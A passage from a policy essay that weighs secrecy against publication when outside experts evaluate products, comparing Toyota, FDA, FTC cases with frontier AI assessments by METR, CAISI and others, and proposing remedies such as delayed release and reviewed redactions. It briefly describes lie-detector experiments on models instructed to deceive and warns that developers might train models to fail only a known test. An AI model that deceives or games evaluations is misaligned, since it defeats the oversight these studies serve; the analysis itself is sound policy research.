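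Whatever happened in this case, other employees may now be more careful, and an evaluator would have trouble noticing. Some of METR's most useful explanations came from its fifteen interviews at Anthropic, and a nervous researcher could have left out the same facts without lying. Companies could reduce the problem by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Employees who are legally required to answer a regulator's questions have firmer protection than those who answer METR's questions under company policy.

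### How much an auditor needs

A regulator that wanted to do work like METR's would first have to decide what to demand. Goyal and colleagues provide some figures in their experiments on trading access for data and computing power. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open-weight language models. The training data were transcripts in which the models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive.

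The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Transcripts available | No access to hidden layers | Access to one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts could therefore gain a great deal from inspecting the model's internals once. If the developer refused access, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts would score almost as high, at 0.90 instead of 0.92. A detector with 25 times as many parameters improved the score by at most 0.035, so a larger computing budget would have been a poor substitute for access or more transcripts.

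More data or computing power cannot always make up for limited access. In the experiment where the developer swapped in responses to other inputs, an auditor who saw only the final answers scored about 0.5 regardless of how much of either it had. More access does not guarantee success either. With all the data and every layer, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds.

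These were laboratory tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, so a regulator should not copy the numbers into a rule. The useful lesson is that a regulator should decide what it wants to find out before negotiating over access. For example, answering METR's question about the pace of research required internal records and people who could explain them.

### What regulators can copy from METR

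Regulators could easily adopt METR's redaction statement. When the Federal Trade Commission released PwC's assessments of Facebook, readers could see the redactions but could not tell that one covered a warning about phone makers. If the commission had had to say whether the redactions affected the findings, someone would probably have asked about that one. The table of withheld evidence is worth copying too, because a court, a legislator or another regulator could use it to see what to request. Mowshowitz has already suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

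Governments are gaining some of this expertise anyway. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and is working with Britain's AI Security Institute. Its staff can explain to both how to measure the pace of research at an AI company, though they presumably cannot share what Anthropic redacted.

METR's access, by contrast, depended on Anthropic's consent. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making its models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could report only that the check had not taken place. The AI Office could have demanded the figures if they were relevant to whether Anthropic was obeying the AI Act, and the Commission could have fined the company for refusing.

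## What the cases share, where they differ, and which remedies fit

The eight cases differ in whether the investigator could compel access, in where the secrecy came from and in how much outsiders eventually learned.

| Case | Who lent the expertise | Source of secrecy | Was access compulsory? | What became public | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's software | NASA; later, experts for injured drivers | Trade secrets | Toyota cooperated with NASA; a court gave the drivers' experts access | A redacted report, then trial testimony | Rival carmakers and foreign regulators |
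| Drug review | Advisory committees, alongside the FDA's own reviewers | Trade secrets and commercial confidentiality | Yes, for any company that wants to sell a drug | Reviews of approved drugs and, since 2025, many rejection letters | Doctors, patients and researchers |
| State attorneys general and the FTC | Lawyers' consultants; PwC, which Facebook paid | Investigative secrecy and trade secrets | Yes | Complaints, settlements and redacted assessments | Users, researchers and states outside a joint inquiry |
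| X's algorithm | French researchers; the Commission's own specialists | Investigative and professional secrecy | Yes for the Commission; X refused the French request | Part of X's code and a decision on other breaches | Users, academics and other regulators |
| EU AI Act | Experts whom the Commission may appoint | Professional secrecy | Yes | No evaluation so far | The public and most foreign regulators |
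| CAISI | Government testers, with universities and other agencies | Company agreements, classification and official orders | No | Detailed results for Chinese models, fewer for American ones | Researchers, allies and smaller developers |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers | Export-control confidentiality and a private report | The order was compulsory, but Amazon volunteered its findings | Anthropic's account | Customers, other developers and most of Congress |
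| METR at Anthropic | METR | An agreement with the company | No | Conclusions and a list of withheld evidence | Other evaluators, researchers and governments |

Several errors and omissions came to light because someone else obtained the evidence through a channel the original investigators did not control, such as a court order for Toyota's code, a public records request for FDA reviews or Facebook's letter to a senator. This pattern may partly reflect which mistakes become known, because the public does not see errors that experts correct in confidence.

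The AI cases offer fewer such routes and less time to use them. Public records law has not led to the release of the US framework for reviewing frontier models, and no judge examined the evidence against Fable 5. If a second reading took as long as Toyota's did, developers would have replaced most frontier models before it appeared.

### Which losses have researchers measured?

Only the drug studies measured how much outsiders missed, and neither counted patients who came to harm. Turner and colleagues found that journals overstated antidepressants' benefits by 32%. Lurie and colleagues found that press releases matched 14% of the statements in the FDA's rejection letters. The 14% is the better measure of legal secrecy because only the letters were confidential by law.

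The evidence for other losses consists of single cases. NASA's mistaken figure for Toyota's memory use stood until the trial, and Anthropic's public report sounded more certain than its private one until METR compared them. These cases show that secrecy can hide something important, but not how often it does.

*Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) adds a case in which publication helped. In 2016 the US agency that inspects medical laboratories released its report on the blood-testing company Theranos, which had invoked trade secrets to keep the report confidential. Outside experts used the report to judge Theranos's device too unreliable for a laboratory service, and the company soon voided or revised tens of thousands of test results. The agency might have stopped the testing without publishing the report, since its inspectors had already found an immediate danger to patients, but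 outsiders could not have assessed the device without it.

Other losses are plausible but undemonstrated. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed hundreds of people, the Federal Aviation Administration refused to release technical details of the plane's flight control system. The passengers' group Flyers Rights argued that independent engineers therefore could not evaluate the decision to let the plane fly again. The group is probably right, but its argument does not show that those engineers would have found a fault the agency missed.

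The claim that secrecy holds back research on frontier AI has similar support. Holz argued in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems, nobody outside the labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. This goes slightly too far, since Hugging Face recorded the attack on its own systems and published a timeline. Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish, but named no research that the halt in publication had damaged.

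The evidence that publication drives companies away is also weak. Drug companies mostly stayed out of the FDA's voluntary disclosure trial, but AI developers still share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, which publishes scores.

### Secrecy or a weak audit?

We can separate the harm of secrecy from the harm of a weak audit by asking whether anyone had the right answer while the public had the wrong one, because publication cannot correct an error that nobody has noticed. The FDA had the right answer about the antidepressants. PwC had it when it warned that Facebook barely checked phone makers, but redactions kept that warning from the public. PwC apparently did not identify the danger from apps in time, so publishing its full assessments would not by itself have revealed that danger.

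In the Toyota case, the audit was hurried, and secrecy kept other engineers from correcting it. In the Fable 5 case, outsiders cannot distinguish the effects of haste from those of secrecy without Amazon's report.

Some evidence would be weak even if everyone could read it. In its May review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Releasing every response would have exposed those weaknesses without making the survey informative.

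Lack of independence is a separate problem, which a regulator could not fix by publishing evaluations in full. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public documents that developers issued about their models. The developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves and had funded some of the organisations behind the rest.

Companies may also ignore a sound, published finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Governments had taken up 40 of a broader set of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

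The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because the researchers counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as unresponsive. Still, a regulator that publishes a finding should also require the company to answer it.

### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose an investigator must choose between promising secrecy and publishing the findings. Let *q*<sub>c</sub> be the chance of getting deep access if the findings will stay confidential, and *q*<sub>o</sub> the chance if they will be public. Let *v* be the value of the findings to the investigator, *s* their spillover value to everyone else, and *h* the harm of publishing them. Secrecy is better on average when

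*q*<sub>c</sub>*v* > *q*<sub>o</sub>(*v* + *s* − *h*).

With the illustrative values *q*<sub>c</sub> = 0.9, *q*<sub>o</sub> = 0.5, *v* = 10 and *h* = 0, secrecy is worth 9 and publication is worth 5 + 0.5*s*, so secrecy is worth more only if the spillover value *s* is below 8.

The investigator could also promise to publish only a summary, after a delay. Suppose this promise gives a 0.8 chance of access and preserves 4.8 of a spillover value of 8, or 60%.

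| Arrangement | Chance of deep access | Value if access succeeds | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Full publication | 0.5 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 9 |
| Delayed summary | 0.8 | 10 + 4.8 = 14.8 | 11.84 |

The summary does better than both extremes, and would even if it preserved much less than 60% of the spillover value. At an 80% chance of access, it needs to preserve only about 16% to do better than full secrecy. But if the prospect of a summary cut the chance of access below about 61%, full secrecy would be better. In this example, leaving a lot out of the summary is worthwhile if it keeps the company willing to take part.

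The model treats *v* as fixed, which favors secrecy, because publication could raise it. If outside engineers had read Toyota's code and corrected NASA's figures, NHTSA itself would have had a better report. The model also doesn't help estimate *h*, which could be much larger than *s* for a finding that shows attackers how to use an AI model.

### When access is compulsory

If a company must open its system whether or not the findings become public, *q*<sub>c</sub> and *q*<sub>o</sub> are equal and cancel out. Secrecy is then better only if *h* is greater than *s*. With a 0.9 chance of access either way, publication in the example above would be worth 16.2 and secrecy would still be worth 9.

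Compulsion never guarantees full access. X refused the French prosecutors' request, and a company that obeys an order can still answer narrowly. If publication reduced the chance of deep access from 0.9 to 0.8, secrecy would be the better choice whenever the spillover value was below 1.25, compared with a threshold of 8 in the voluntary case. The access argument for secrecy is therefore much weaker under compulsion, but it still has some force.

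Morten points out that US federal regulators seldom have to rely on voluntary cooperation. Some can keep a product off the market, and most can issue subpoenas or send inspectors. Kapczynski argues that lawmakers may also make disclosure a condition of selling a product, if the information helps explain what the product is. The access argument is therefore strongest for CAISI and METR, which depend on consent, and weak for the FDA and the European AI Office.

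Where access is compulsory, the main remaining reasons for secrecy are security and fairness. Security can justify withholding a great deal. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) strongly criticises the secret US threshold for frontier models but accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

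Fairness justifies less secrecy than companies often claim. Morten quotes a distinction the US Supreme Court drew in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data. A company suffers a competitive loss if a rival copies its secret, but not if customers leave because the data show that its pesticide has harmful side effects. By that reasoning, Toyota could fairly object to another carmaker reading its code, but not to drivers learning of a defect. A company can also fairly ask to answer a finding before it becomes public, but that requires a delay of weeks, not permanent secrecy.

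### Public thresholds

If officials publish a limit, companies know in advance what will bring them under scrutiny. This would have helped other developers after the Fable 5 order. It would also help the smaller companies and researchers who, as Hickok notes, cannot find out where the US threshold lies or whether the government applies it consistently.

A public threshold does not let anyone check whether officials measured a particular model correctly. The main objection to such a threshold is that companies will aim for the number instead of the safety it is supposed to represent. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of this problem in audits, and Meta's housing targets had the same weakness.

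The objection applies mainly to the test questions, which officials can keep secret. They could announce, for example, that they will review any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network without human help. A developer that did not know how the simulated network was built could not easily train its model to fail only that test.

### Published methods

Other regulators and researchers can reuse a testing method even if they never see the results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from a network of government institutes whose ten members include the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. A small institute can learn from such guidance without running or paying for every experiment itself.

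A description of the method also makes a bare result easier to interpret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading AI conference require researchers to state which version of a model they tested, in what environment and with which other components, and what remained uncertain. CAISI or the AI Office could publish the same facts about each evaluation without revealing any test questions. Readers would then know, for instance, whether the testers had switched off the safeguards.

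This remedy leaves outsiders unable to confirm the result. The conference proposal would partly address this with a small panel of experts who check dangerous material in confidence, much as ethics boards review patients' records. The main objection is that developers could use a published method to prepare their models for the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests planting "canary" data, distinctive markers that can later show whether a developer trained a model on the test. These markers can reveal training on copied questions, but not on similar questions the developer wrote itself.

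### Delayed release, as in software security

Software researchers already have a routine for findings that are dangerous to publish immediately. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, sends the technical details to the software's maker and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. If not, it publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019).

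In July 2025 Google Project Zero began to announce the existence of each finding within about a week. Each announcement gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). For example, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in part of Apple's macOS, reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Anyone can see that a problem exists and when to expect the details.

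The deadline seems to work for ordinary software. Security Magazine reported that by early 2020, makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws in time. Under similar rules, officials could have announced the Fable 5 finding in June, given Anthropic the evidence, and published the details by the end of July, 30 days after the repaired model returned. Other developers could then have tested their own models for the same weakness.

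This remedy shortens the time that researchers and rivals lose out, but nobody outside can check the finding during the delay. It would have done little for Anthropic's customers during the 18 days they had no access to Fable 5.

The strongest objection to a publication deadline is that some AI flaws have no fix. A developer can add a classifier to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The same attack may also work on several companies' models, so a repair by one company would not make publication safe. The deadline would need an exception for these cases, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when it applies.

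Unlike most borrowed experts, Project Zero can work without the maker's permission because it studies widely available software, so it can set its own deadline. An evaluator who needs a company's permission for access would first have to get the deadline into the contract.

### Summaries with independently reviewed redactions

METR's statement on what Anthropic had withheld helped readers judge its November assessment, but Anthropic still made the redactions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes tighter terms for assessments by evaluators who work inside companies. The developer would have limited time to correct facts and request redactions, and the evaluator would keep editorial control.

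The paper compares these limits to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under it, a developer could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The rule is sensible, but "commercially sensitive" is broad enough that Anthropic could probably have used it to defend all its November redactions, since they concerned how to speed up AI research.

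Someone other than the company therefore needs to apply the rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the company publish a summary, the auditor attest that it is fair, and an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. An arbitrator might have kept PwC's warning about phone makers in the public version.

METR has used a partial version of this arrangement. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. Four competing developers accepted those terms, which suggests that editorial independence need not deter companies from taking part. They might be less willing to accept an arbitrator who could overrule their decisions about which evidence to disclose.

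That is the main objection to this remedy, and the model above helps explain why it matters. A reviewed summary is more useful than an unreviewed one only if companies keep giving access. Even with reviewed redactions, researchers cannot repeat the work because they still do not see the withheld data.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings but would have to make the assessment's purpose and dates public. This is a weak protection, but it would reveal how many assessments had gone unpublished, as the FDA's list of trials did for antidepressants.

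### Legal routes between regulators

Regulators that can share confidential findings need not repeat each other's analysis. Drug regulators already exchange files this way, and so do American states that investigate a company together. The EU's AI Act allows similar exchanges with foreign regulators, and an agreement with the UK or Japan would be useful if either had doubts about the same model as the EU.

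Researchers and the public gain nothing directly from these exchanges. A regulator also has to know a finding exists before requesting it, so a public list of evaluations would make the legal route much more useful.

The usual objection to confidential assistance is the risk of leaks, which grows with every recipient. A less obvious problem is that regulators may stop checking findings for themselves. They should therefore get the data and method as well as the conclusion, and repeat at least part of the work.

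### Release on settlement

A settlement is a good time for an authority to release technical findings, because the company wants the case to end and the authority no longer needs to protect its investigation. The timing is especially important for the Federal Trade Commission, which needs a company's consent to publish that company's secrets and could ask for it as a term of the settlement.

Without such a term, evidence can stay hidden for a long time. Morten cites a Reuters investigation which found that judges had carelessly sealed supposed trade secrets, concealing for decades how drug manufacturers fuelled opioid abuse and the rollover danger of General Motors SUVs. An attorney general who settled with a chatbot company could insist that a summary of the expert's tests, and the method behind them, become public on the same day.

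Releasing findings at settlement does nothing for investigations that close without one, including those that clear the company. It also comes late, perhaps after the company has replaced the model. The main objection is that companies will fight longer if settling gives private plaintiffs evidence to use against them. An authority could respond by accepting a lower penalty in return for disclosure, which would often be worthwhile for the public, but not if people were still using a dangerous product during the negotiations.

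### Controlled release to researchers

Morten proposes that other regulators adopt the controlled sharing that Morten and Kapczynski had suggested for drug trial data. A regulator could let selected outsiders study collections of corporate secrets, which Morten calls "bounded gardens", on its own terms. Researchers would submit a plan for their work and for keeping the data safe, then sign an agreement not to use the data commercially or pass it on. The regulator could also let them run queries without downloading anything. Fan (2015) had earlier proposed giving trained researchers access under the supervision of ethics boards.

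The idea relies on a difference in motive, since safety researchers want to know whether a product is dangerous and competitors want to copy it. If the regulator can give researchers access while excluding competitors, the secret keeps most of its commercial value.

Similar programmes already exist. The US National Institutes of Health shares medical research data under such agreements, and Morten found no reported misuse over many years. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, had approved about 40 institutions to use its claims data by September 2022, and some can analyse the data in an online environment that hides patients' identities. Both programmes mainly protect patients' privacy, so they are only partial precedents for protecting trade secrets. Health Canada offers a closer precedent because it can give researchers companies' confidential business information for non-commercial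 health projects.

Many American officials believe such sharing would be illegal. The Trade Secrets Act of 1948 makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets, and Written Description's *Do Federal Agencies Have More Power To "Break" Corporate Secrets* (2022) called the ban on disclosure the "prevailing wisdom". But the Act applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law". Morten argues that an agency can authorise disclosure by adopting a regulation after public consultation, unless the statute that created the agency forbids it. The post called this argument provocative but "ultimately compelling".

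Companies could still claim compensation, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Morten argues that under *Ruckelshaus*, an agency may owe compensation only if it promised secrecy, and that even then a court cannot block a release that serves the public. Morten found only one case since 1979 in which a court had stopped a federal agency's voluntary disclosure because it violated the Trade Secrets Act. In that case, the Navy planned to show a contractor's drawings to rival bidders, the kind of commercial use that controlled release would prevent.

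Of all the remedies, this would do the most for public science, because researchers could test a finding instead of just reading about it. It would leave out competitors and ordinary readers, and it covers only what the regulator holds. NHTSA could not have lent out Toyota's code, because NASA had agreed to leave it in Toyota's rooms. The AI Office may never hold a copy of a model's weights, and it must delete data it no longer needs. In such cases, researchers would have to work on the developer's own servers through structured access.

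The most common objection is that companies will stop sharing. Morten answers that regulators can compel them, which is convincing for the FDA but not for CAISI, which has no such power. Peter Doshi's court victory over Health Canada's confidentiality agreement also gives companies some reason to doubt that the controls will last.

For frontier models, the risk of a leak is the more serious objection to controlled release. A regulator can fine or exclude a researcher who misuses hospital data, but a penalty will not undo the release of a method for making a weapon. Controlled release therefore suits evaluations of accuracy, discrimination or privacy much better than tests of biological or hacking ability, which would have to be limited to a far smaller group with security clearance.

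### Where to start

Buccafusco et al. (2025) conclude that piecemeal limits, adapted to their context, are the most workable way to restrain trade secrecy for now. The eight cases support that view because the authorities' powers differ so much.

A testing centre that depends on companies' consent should begin with the disclosures that burden companies least. CAISI could announce each completed evaluation with its date, purpose and model version, then add a reviewed summary once the model is on sale. Even this would need careful contracts, because the June order makes early government access to models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

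Authorities that can compel access should disclose more. The AI Office could publish a summary of every completed evaluation, including those that find no fault, and let vetted researchers examine the less dangerous data. American agencies with similar powers should write their disclosure rules before they collect the material, because they could owe compensation if they promise secrecy and later disclose it.
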